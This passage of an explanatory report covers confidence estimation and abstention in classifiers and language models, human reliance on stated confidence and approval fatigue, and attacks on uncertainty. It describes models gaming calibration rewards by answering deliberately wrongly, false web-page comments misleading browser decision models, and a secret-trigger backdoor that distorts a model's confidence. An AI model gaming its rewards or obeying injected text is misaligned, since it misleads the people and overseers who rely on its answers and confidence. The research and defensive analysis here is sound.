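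With three classes, temperature scaling can change how a network ranks images by confidence. Suppose a network gives one image the probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another 0.58, 0.42 and almost zero. At a temperature of T = 2, confidence falls to 0.46 for the first image and 0.54 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot cite work in which such changes slightly improved the separation of right outputs from wrong ones. In their own tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly reduced the calibration error but hardly changed how far the networks' rankings fell short of a perfect one.

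A temperature fitted in one set of conditions may be wrong in another. Suppose outputs with an original confidence of 0.99 are correct 95% of the time in clear weather and 70% of the time in fog, and a fifth of these outputs in the calibration set come from fog. An increasing function of confidence must give them all the same new value, and the value that matches their average accuracy is 0.90. In fog, these outputs are still overconfident by 20 percentage points.

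### Ensembles

An ensemble can change the ranking because it adds information. The engineer trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Suppose a single network gives "pedestrian" a confidence of 0.9 in two images. In the first image, the other four networks also give 0.9, so the average stays at 0.9. In the second, two of the others give 0.9 and two give 0.1, so the average falls to 0.58 and the system can treat the image as doubtful.

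In the CIFAR-100 tests, ensembles of five networks came closer to a perfect ranking than temperature scaling or the abstention training described below. But five networks take about five times as much computing, both in training and in use, which is a serious problem for a car that has to process ten images a second.

Developers can save several intermediate versions of one network during training and measure how much they disagree, which takes less computation than training separate networks. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, this matches or beats other methods of abstention. The car's computer still has to run each saved version.

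On unfamiliar images, an ensemble helps only if its networks disagree, and as noted earlier, they can all make the same error.

### Learned confidence estimates

A second, smaller network can learn to predict when a classifier is wrong. Corbière and colleagues train a classifier as usual and then freeze it. They attach five extra layers that take the classifier's internal features and output a single confidence value.

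These layers learn to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose the classifier outputs "car 0.7, pedestrian 0.2, post 0.1" for an image of a pedestrian. Its ordinary confidence is 0.7, but the true class has a probability of only 0.2, and this low value indicates the error. If the true-class probability is above 0.5, the classifier must be right. Nobody knows the true class when the system is in use, so the extra layers estimate this probability from the features.

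The following results show how well low confidence picked out the classifiers' errors, measured by average precision.

| Images | Ordinary confidence | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 37.7% | 57.4% |
| Photographed house numbers | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% |
| Road scenes, for each pixel | 48.5% | 50.5% |

The learned estimate did better every time, but the gains were small except on the handwritten digits. The extra layers add little computing time. Their main weakness is that they have few errors to learn from, because a good classifier makes few mistakes on its training images. Setting aside a tenth of the images for this purpose did not solve the problem. On the handwritten digits, average precision fell to 33%, below that of ordinary confidence, because the small set contained too few errors.

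Corbière and colleagues did not test their method under distribution shift, but an experiment with language models suggests that such shift can be a problem for learned estimates too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a program that learns which of a model's answers to show. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it showed more answers and a smaller share of them were wrong. On a second set of questions, the ranking of answers by confidence improved, but the net score was negative because the calibration came from a different dataset. Better ranking is therefore not enough if the threshold for showing an answer is wrong.

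### Training a classifier to abstain

Engineers can train a network to classify and abstain at the same time, instead of adding a confidence estimate after training. Some methods add an output for abstaining, and others change the penalty that training minimises. Rabanser and Papernot tested one called self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the labels of uncertain training images with the network's own predictions. It slightly improved both calibration and ranking on CIFAR-100. These methods require retraining the classifier, which can change its accuracy as well as its confidence.

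Rabanser and Papernot also tested how abstention performs when test images change, using artificially corrupted photographs and cancer-detection images from a different hospital. As the corruption became more severe, the classifiers became confidently wrong, and withholding low-confidence outputs removed fewer of the errors. The researchers recommend combining abstention with a separate check for changed conditions.

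A more accurate classifier also helps, because it makes fewer errors. In the same experiments, larger networks came closer to a perfect ranking on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. But no method can separate right outputs from wrong ones if the input lacks the necessary information, as with the grey smudges in fog.

### Rewarding language models for accuracy and calibration

As explained earlier, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers encourages a language model to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence q with each answer and add the Brier score to the reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

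c − (q − c)²

A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model earns the most by stating q = p, because the Brier score is proper. Its average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model also earns the most by giving the answer that is most likely to be correct.

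Both parts of the formula are necessary, and their relative size matters. A model could also deliberately give a wrong answer with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. The table compares the average reward for this trick with the average reward for an honest answer.

| Reward | Honest answer, p = 0.3 | Honest answer, p = 0.9 | Deliberately wrong, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0 |
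| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0 |

An honest answer beats the trick at both probabilities only under RLCR. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. Its calibration error and accuracy were both zero. The logarithmic score caused the same collapse in a toy task of predicting the next draw from a random process, but not on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph.

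The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two-thirds of these, so that training included questions the model could not answer reliably. They then tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

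| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics problems, similar training reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with nearly the same accuracy. RLCR also did better than the other methods on unfamiliar questions, but its average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. The gains also depend on the model. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

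RLCR also improved separation. After training with the correctness reward, a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher stated confidence. With RLCR, it had the higher confidence 69% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the probabilities that the model trained with the correctness reward assigned to the words of its answers already separated right from wrong 72% of the time, although they were badly calibrated. Recalibrating those probabilities could therefore have given similar separation on this dataset without the new training. On the other six datasets, RLCR did better, at 68% compared with 60%.

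RLCR makes responses longer because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. The average HotpotQA response grew from 92 to 249 tokens. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used only 113 tokens, and its calibration error was 0.09.

Later work has extended the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards let a model score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. The Brier term, for example, is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness. They also found that models exploit unsafe rewards on realistic datasets by answering selected questions wrongly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a Brier-based reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

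Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that favour caution. One gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, stating q = 0.9 loses about twice as much average reward as stating q = 0.7, whereas both reduce the average reward equally under RLCR. In their experiments, models tended towards overconfidence or underconfidence as expected from the reward used. Engineers could use such a reward where confident errors are especially dangerous, but the model would then abstain more often than necessary at a given threshold.

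### Can training make a model abstain too much?

Training can make a model abstain on almost everything if it is allowed to abstain. Che and colleagues studied this with the exam-style reward described above. With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, a model that gets 60% of questions right loses an average of 1.2 points per question if it answers everything, so it would do better to abstain on everything. The best policy would be to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%.

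Training may never reach that policy. The model's tendency to answer depends partly on parameters shared by all questions, so losses on hard questions make it less likely to answer easy ones too. Once it rarely answers, it gets little feedback about which questions it should answer. The strength of this feedback is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1%.

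Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original version, which should pull it back towards answering. Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −1.2 towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

A common way of processing rewards adds another problem. The software samples several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 responses are abstentions, the remaining answer gets about +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether the original penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 100. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, instead of 82%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that if all the sampled responses are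 answers, subtracting the average removes the penalty for answering, so the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

In experiments, within ten training steps, the penalty stopped a 1.5-billion-parameter model from answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model later began to answer again, but Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once. Their proof applies to simplified models and does not fully cover ordinary language models. The experiments show that the collapse can happen in practice, but not how often it would happen in a large commercial model.

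The proposed remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and scores the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. A separate program then applies Chow's threshold when the model is in use. RLCR trains models in this way. In the experiments, this kind of training increased accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered at the same time.

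Training models to abstain sometimes works. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifted the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers, much as moving a threshold does. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for identifying the missing information. The model abstained on more of the unanswerable questions and still performed well on the answerable ones.

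There is little sign that RLCR itself makes models too cautious. On unfamiliar questions, its models were still overconfident, and sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. But calibrated confidence can greatly increase abstention when a system accepts only answers above a high confidence threshold. After training with the correctness reward, nearly all of the model's stated confidences on HotpotQA were above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let through almost every answer, even though 37% were wrong. With RLCR, many confidences were between 0.4 and 0.8. The same threshold would block most of the errors, but also many correct answers, because seven in ten answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.7 are right.

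## What do people do with a machine's stated confidence?

A program can apply a confidence threshold exactly, but in many safety-critical tasks a person makes the final decision. That person may trust a wrong answer that sounds certain, approve repeated requests without reading them, or prefer a narrow range to a correct one. Researchers have measured all three, though mostly with paid participants on simple tasks.

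### Trusting wrong answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether people can tell from a language model's wording how likely its answer is to be right. Each of 301 people recruited online saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from three models that are now old: GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o, which answered short trivia questions.

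The participants did not see the models' internal probabilities, which were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75–78% of the time. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their own estimates were higher for the right answer only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Participants also overestimated the accuracy of the two models that answered multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50–55% of these questions right, which may be less than participants expected from everyday use. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

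On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. The published figures imply that participants accepted about 78% of the model's wrong answers and 86% of its right ones. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants trusted explanations more when they expressed more certainty. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

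Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two matched. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. The result may not apply to experts, because a radiologist who receives the same warning can examine the scan again or order another test.

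A well-calibrated confidence score can also mislead someone who combines it with their own judgement. Suppose the answers an AI gives with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when the user is also fairly sure and 50% of the time when the user is unsure. An unsure user who relies on the 0.8 will be wrong half the time.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play an online card game with an AI's help. They varied how well the AI's confidence agreed with the players' own, and players benefited more from the AI when the agreement was better. Recalibrating the AI's confidence to account for the players' confidence improved both the agreement and the results. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines whether people's own confidence also shifts towards the AI's. If it does,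 agreement between a person and an AI is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Alarms and approval requests

A heart monitor may sound an alarm because a patient is brushing their teeth, and a nurse then has to decide whether anything is wrong. Frequent false alarms put the nurse in much the same position as someone working with an AI system that keeps handing over cases it can't decide.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm at 77 intensive-care beds in a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. Earlier research cited in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness,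 and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* had estimated that between 86% and 99.5% of monitor alarms were false.

Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

With about eight false alarms for every real one, checking each alarm is worthwhile if missing a real one is more than eight times as bad as a needless check, as it clearly is when a patient's heart has stopped. But if each check took one minute, 187 alarms per bed per day would take more than three hours, and a nurse with two such beds would spend about a quarter of every shift checking alarms.

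Alarm fatigue means that staff become desensitized to alarms because there are so many and most don't matter. In 2010, a patient at a US hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't record how staff responded, so their figures don't show how many real alarms staff missed. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a 2005–2006 survey of more than 1,300 US hospital staff, in which 78% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately.

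People can also stop paying close attention to a software agent's requests for permission. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, asked all users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

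The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but testers who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why an automatic check would replace most permission requests by default for many users.

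Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. They may examine plans more carefully because these are larger and less frequent decisions, or they may simply prefer a different approach. Sixty-two percent of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files.

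If people approve requests without checking them, handing them doubtful cases provides little protection. In the example at the start of this report, the detector makes 50 errors in 1,000 images and a check withholds 40 of them. If a person reviewed the withheld outputs and caught only 13.6% of those 40 errors, about 45 of the 50 would still get through.

### Preferring a narrow range to a correct one

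People often prefer a precise estimate to a vague one, even if the precise one is wrong. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three experiments on this preference, in which people ranked estimates. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the questions, how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. About 90% of participants preferred the estimate "140–150" to "50–300", although they knew that the correct answer was 159, which only the wider range contains.

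This preference may be rational. The interval score described earlier adds a range's width to a penalty for missing the true value, and lower is better. At the 90% level, the penalty is 20 per unit missed, so "140–150", which misses by 9, scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, better than the 250 for "50–300". At the 95% level, the penalty doubles and the narrow range scores 370, worse than the wide one.

In the researchers' model, people balance a range's width against its error, measured relative to that width. If the correct answer is 159, the estimates "120–140" and "130–132" miss it by similar amounts, but the midpoint of the first is off by about 1.5 times the range's width and the midpoint of the second by 14 times. The second estimate may seem worse because its narrow range implies more precision than it has.

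People also produce ranges that are too narrow. In the 1997 study, 43 people answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges meant to have a 95% chance of containing the answer. Only 43% of the ranges did. A typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The group's ranges were not significantly wider than those of another group, who chose whatever precision felt comfortable, as if a friend had asked.

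Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width of a range to show roughly how far off they might be, instead of giving limits that almost certainly contain the answer. They also point out that a listener can appreciate a precise estimate immediately but may not learn until later that it was wrong. If the people who rate language models' answers also prefer precise estimates, preference training could encourage models to give narrow ranges.

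Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers should be. Those who knew little about a question often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified, apparently because a vaguer one would have been uninformative. When people were allowed to say "don't know", they could avoid choosing between an unjustified answer and an uninformative one. For the same reason, a display that reads "distance unknown" may be better than one that reads "5 to 120 metres", provided that the driver or planner has a safe response to it.

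### Do prediction sets help people decide?

Researchers often assume that people make better decisions when they can see how uncertain a model is. Several large experiments have tested this with conformal prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the right one with a stated probability.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 450 people recruited through an online platform. One group received no help, another always saw the model's three most likely labels, and the third saw a conformal set, whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. The fixed and varying sets were about equally likely to contain the right label, and the people who saw them were told how often they did.

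The table shows the effect of conformal sets on accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how much individual participants' accuracy varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Task | Average labels in conformal set | Improvement over no help | Improvement over three fixed labels | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | People with sets |
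| Identifying the emotion in a comment | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Model alone |
| Classifying names in a sentence | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Model alone |

With conformal sets, people were more accurate in all three tasks but not consistently faster. In two of the tasks, the model alone would have done better. In the emotion task, its most likely label was right 67.2% of the time, while people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time. Involving a person therefore makes sense mainly when they have information the model lacks or must take responsibility for the decision.

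The trial may also overstate how much such sets would help in practice. Participants saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn when to trust the sets. A doctor may not find out for months whether a diagnosis was right.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got less favourable results with 600 people. Participants labelled photographs with no help, with the model's most likely label, with its ten most likely labels, or with a conformal set. On ordinary photographs, people with conformal sets were less accurate than people with the model's most likely labels. On photographs that the researchers degraded with effects such as blur, snow and frost, conformal sets had some advantage, especially when they were small.

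The two trials' results probably differ because they compared conformal sets with different displays. Cresswell and colleagues showed the three fixed labels without probabilities, so only the conformal group could see how uncertain the model was about each case. Zhang and colleagues showed a probability beside each of the most likely labels. On ordinary photographs these probabilities were well calibrated, so people already had a good guide to the model's uncertainty. The probabilities were less reliable on degraded photographs, where the conformal sets did better. Participants were willing to pay about the same for each display, so their preferences were a poor guide to which was best.

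### How the size of a set affects people

Large conformal sets can be hard to use. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 5% of the ordinary test photographs had sets with more than 60 labels.

People in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues were less accurate when the set was larger, but the extra labels may not have been the cause. The model gives larger sets for difficult cases, and people without any help also did worse on those cases. The researchers therefore repeated the emotion task with the same model and larger sets. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77, a difference that could be due to chance.

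*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) provides stronger evidence, because it tested every set the method could produce for each image. It collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 images into 16 categories. People were more accurate with smaller sets, except on images so easy that the size didn't matter.

In this experiment, some participants had to choose a label from the set, while others could also choose "Other" and give a different label. Those who had to choose from the set did better, so on average, going outside the set caused more errors than it prevented. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the model.

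However, people who must choose from the set will always err when the right label is missing. Suppose a doctor must diagnose 1,000 patients using sets with 95% coverage, so the right diagnosis is missing for 50 patients. If the doctor would have diagnosed 30 of those 50 correctly without help, the system causes 30 errors. It still improves the doctor's overall accuracy if it prevents more than 30 errors among the other 950 patients.

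Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. They developed a way to keep it below a chosen frequency, but found a trade-off between reducing this harm and improving accuracy. The limit matters most if the missing diagnoses are rare diseases an expert would have recognised.

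Sets also leave out information that a person may need. If the car's detector outputs "pedestrian or plastic bag", the driver can't tell whether the chance of a pedestrian is 1% or 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a conformal set is not fully defined and discusses several strategies. A display that adds a calibrated probability to each label would help the driver weigh the danger, though it would take longer to read.

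### Words, numbers and time pressure

Phrases such as "somewhat sure" are easy to understand, but people may take them to mean different probabilities. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) studied the effect of using numbers instead, in survey experiments with national security professionals. Numerical probabilities in an assessment made the professionals less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when they estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

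Numbers may therefore make people more cautious when they receive an assessment and more overconfident when they give one. Extra caution may help a doctor who has time for another test, but it may not help a driver who has only seconds before reaching a pedestrian. The experiments used assessments made by people, so they don't establish whether an AI system should express its confidence in words or numbers.

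The national security professionals were experts, but they were answering a survey. The participants in the trials of prediction sets were members of the public with no time limit. Cresswell and colleagues showed each photograph for only 0.22 seconds, which made the object harder to recognise but did not limit the time to decide. The nurses in the alarm study were experts working under real pressure, but the study did not compare ways of showing uncertainty.

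## Can an attacker cause these failures on purpose?

Researchers have designed attacks for each of the three failures, and protesters in San Francisco have stopped driverless taxis using only traffic cones. An attacker who wants the car in the earlier examples to hit someone can try to make the system report a wrong output, such as "plastic bag", with high confidence. An attacker who wants the car to stop can leave the correct output, "pedestrian", unchanged but lower the system's confidence in it, so that the system keeps withholding the output or sends it to a person for review. An attacker can also try to widen the distance range until the planner can't use it.

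*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "overconfidence attack" for an attempt to lower a system's stated uncertainty. This threatens the system's integrity, because people act on outputs they should reject. For example, bad lighting might make a program that counts people in crowd video give too low a number. If an attacker has suppressed the program's uncertainty, the police have no reason to doubt the count. An underconfidence attack raises the uncertainty and threatens the system's availability. In a hospital, it could make doctors spend time rechecking tumour outlines that were already right.

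### Damaging confidence without changing the answers

A classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, so a small change to an image can alter the confidence without altering the answer. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made such changes to lower a network's confidence in its right answers and raise its confidence in its wrong ones. They discarded any change that would have produced a different answer.

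One version of the attack had access only to the target network's answers and used ten other networks to work out the changes. It also needed the true label of every image, which a real attacker might have to guess with another accurate model. The table shows the results for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The error rate is averaged over all confidence thresholds.

| Average change to each colour value, in steps of 1/255 | Average error rate among accepted answers | Accuracy on all images |
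|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.2% | 76.0% |
| 0.9 | 43.7% | 76.0% |
| 5.3 | 45.7% | 76.0% |

If the confidence values were random, the average error rate would be 24%, the same as for all images. The actual average is 43.7%, so the confidence values are worse than random, and a user who accepts only the most confident answers gets a higher error rate than one who accepts everything. When Galil and El-Yaniv had full access to another network, EfficientNetB0, they made almost all of its 20% most confident answers wrong.

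An attack on a network trained to abstain raised its error rate on the images it accepted from 0.67% to 8.29%. Without any abstention the error rate would have been about 6.5%, so under attack, abstaining raised the error rate instead of lowering it.

An accuracy test can't detect such an attack, even on the altered images, because the classifier's answers stay the same. In the example at the start of this report, the detector passes 890 right outputs and 10 wrong ones to the planner, and withholds 60 right and 40 wrong. Suppose an attacker pushes half of the 890 below the threshold and all 40 withheld errors above it. The planner then receives 445 right outputs and 50 wrong ones. The error rate of the outputs it receives rises from 1.1% to 10.1% and availability falls from 90% to 49.5%, but the classifier is still right on 95% of the images.

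Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks, and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the networks. In one experiment they mixed 600 images from familiar classes with 900 from classes absent from the training data. Without an attack, the networks were more uncertain about the unfamiliar images and rejected those first. Under a strong enough attack, they rejected the familiar images first.

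An ensemble may be harder to attack than a single network and still be a poor choice against an attacker. Galil and El-Yaniv found that an ensemble resisted their attack better than a single network, and that larger ensembles did better still. Ledda and colleagues found a five-network ensemble the least robust of the methods they tested, but they compared it only with other special methods, such as running one network many times with random parts switched off, and not with a single network's ordinary confidence.

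High uncertainty is not a reliable sign of an attack either. Ledda and colleagues cite a defence that used uncertainty to catch 96% of manipulated images, with false alarms on 1% of normal ones. A later attack designed to evade it succeeded 98% of the time, though it had to change the images much more. Training the network on manipulated images, the usual defence against attacks on accuracy, gave little protection against attacks on uncertainty in the one test of it by Galil and El-Yaniv. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found only one earlier work proposing a defence designed for such attacks.

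### Manipulating a language model's confidence

A language model's stated confidence is part of its reply, so changes to the prompt can affect it. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) searched for small changes in wording or spelling that kept a question's meaning but lowered the confidence. They needed to see only the model's replies. Where an attack worked, confidence fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A drop from 90% to 70%, for example, would make a system abstain if it accepts only answers above 80%.

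Many attempts had no effect. The more effective of two attacks on GPT-4o, the newest model in the study, lowered its confidence on 47% of questions, by an average of 12 points. A fixed string of words added to the instructions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, caused the largest drop in average confidence, about 30 points. Such a string would affect every later user of the system.

These attacks often changed the answers too. In the GPT-4o test, a quarter of the answers that had been right became wrong. A tester would notice this by measuring accuracy on the altered questions, not just the original ones.

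Obadinma and Zhu also tried altered questions that other researchers had designed to reduce accuracy. The models made more mistakes, but their stated confidence fell by at most 5%. This is a weakness for safety, because confidence should fall when more answers are wrong, though Obadinma and Zhu count it as robustness.

An attacker can also hide the manipulation in the model itself. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes further training a model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions so that it becomes far less certain whenever a question contains a secret trigger. According to the paper, the model is as useful as before, so a buyer who tests it without the trigger should find nothing wrong with its accuracy or confidence. The attack requires access to the model's training, so it is mainly a risk for people who use models from sources they can't check.

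### False claims on a web page

The most recent experiments concern fast decision models, which choose an action and give it a probability without writing out any reasoning. Software can use them to operate a web browser. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) tested two versions of TypeSafe's Jev, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1 on 1,440 simple calculations, such as deciding which of two numbers on a page is larger. The simulated attacker could change only a comment on the page, and used it either to state a false result or to claim that the numbers meant something else.

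On clean pages, the models were right 91% of the time, and their expected calibration error was 2.6%. The false comments raised the calibration error to about 36%. On 81% of the tasks, at least one of the two comments made the model choose the wrong action the attacker wanted.

A confidence threshold gave little protection. Li and colleagues looked at tasks that a model got right on the clean page but wrong after the attack. In six of the eight combinations of model and comment type, most of these errors had a confidence of at least 0.8. Raising the threshold could also increase the error rate among the accepted choices.

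False meanings could still mislead a model that resisted false results. When the task was to compare two numbers, a false result misled Jev 1.13 in 55% of cases and its successor, Jev 1.14, in only 6%, but a false meaning still misled Jev 1.14 in 82%. When Li and colleagues told the models to weigh outside claims cautiously against the page's own records, false results became less effective, but false meanings became more effective against three of the four models.

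A little reasoning helped much more. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model as Luna Decisions, wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average and answered correctly on 96% of the manipulated pages, compared with 39% for Luna Decisions. This comparison used only 48 tasks, and the two products may differ in other ways. The reasoning also raised the average response time from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. The extra 1.65 seconds hardly matter for most web pages, but a car at 50 km/h travels 23 metres in that time.

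### Robust conformal prediction

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, and an attacker who alters the input breaks this condition. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that small changes to the input can destroy the coverage, and introduced a robust version of the method. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a different attack, which searches for an imperceptible change to the input that makes the prediction set as large as possible.

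Robust conformal prediction assumes that the attacker can change an input only by a limited amount. For images, the limit is usually a distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out the usual argument, which runs as follows for 90% coverage:

1. The ordinary set for the original image contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%.
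2. The system receives only the altered image, but the original must lie within distance r of it. The system calculates how much each label's score could have changed within that distance, and keeps every label that might have been in the original set.
3. The robust set therefore contains the whole original set, so it also contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

The hard part is calculating how much the scores could have changed. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks built to limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Other methods add random noise to the input and use the results to calculate a limit on the change in scores. *One Sample is Enough* needs only one noisy copy of each input, but its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees coverage of altered inputs on average, but not that every input covered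 before the attack stays covered.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that the robust guarantee, like the ordinary one, does not depend on the model's accuracy.

The extra width depends on how far an attacker could have moved the scores. The distance detector calibrated on 19 obstacles gave an interval of 38 to 42 metres. If permitted changes to the image can shift its estimate by at most 3 metres, the robust interval is 35 to 45 metres, two and a half times as wide. A car that needs 35 metres to stop could still stop in time for an obstacle at the near end of that interval, but with no margin. If the possible shift is 4 metres, the interval starts at 34 metres, which is too short for the car to stop.

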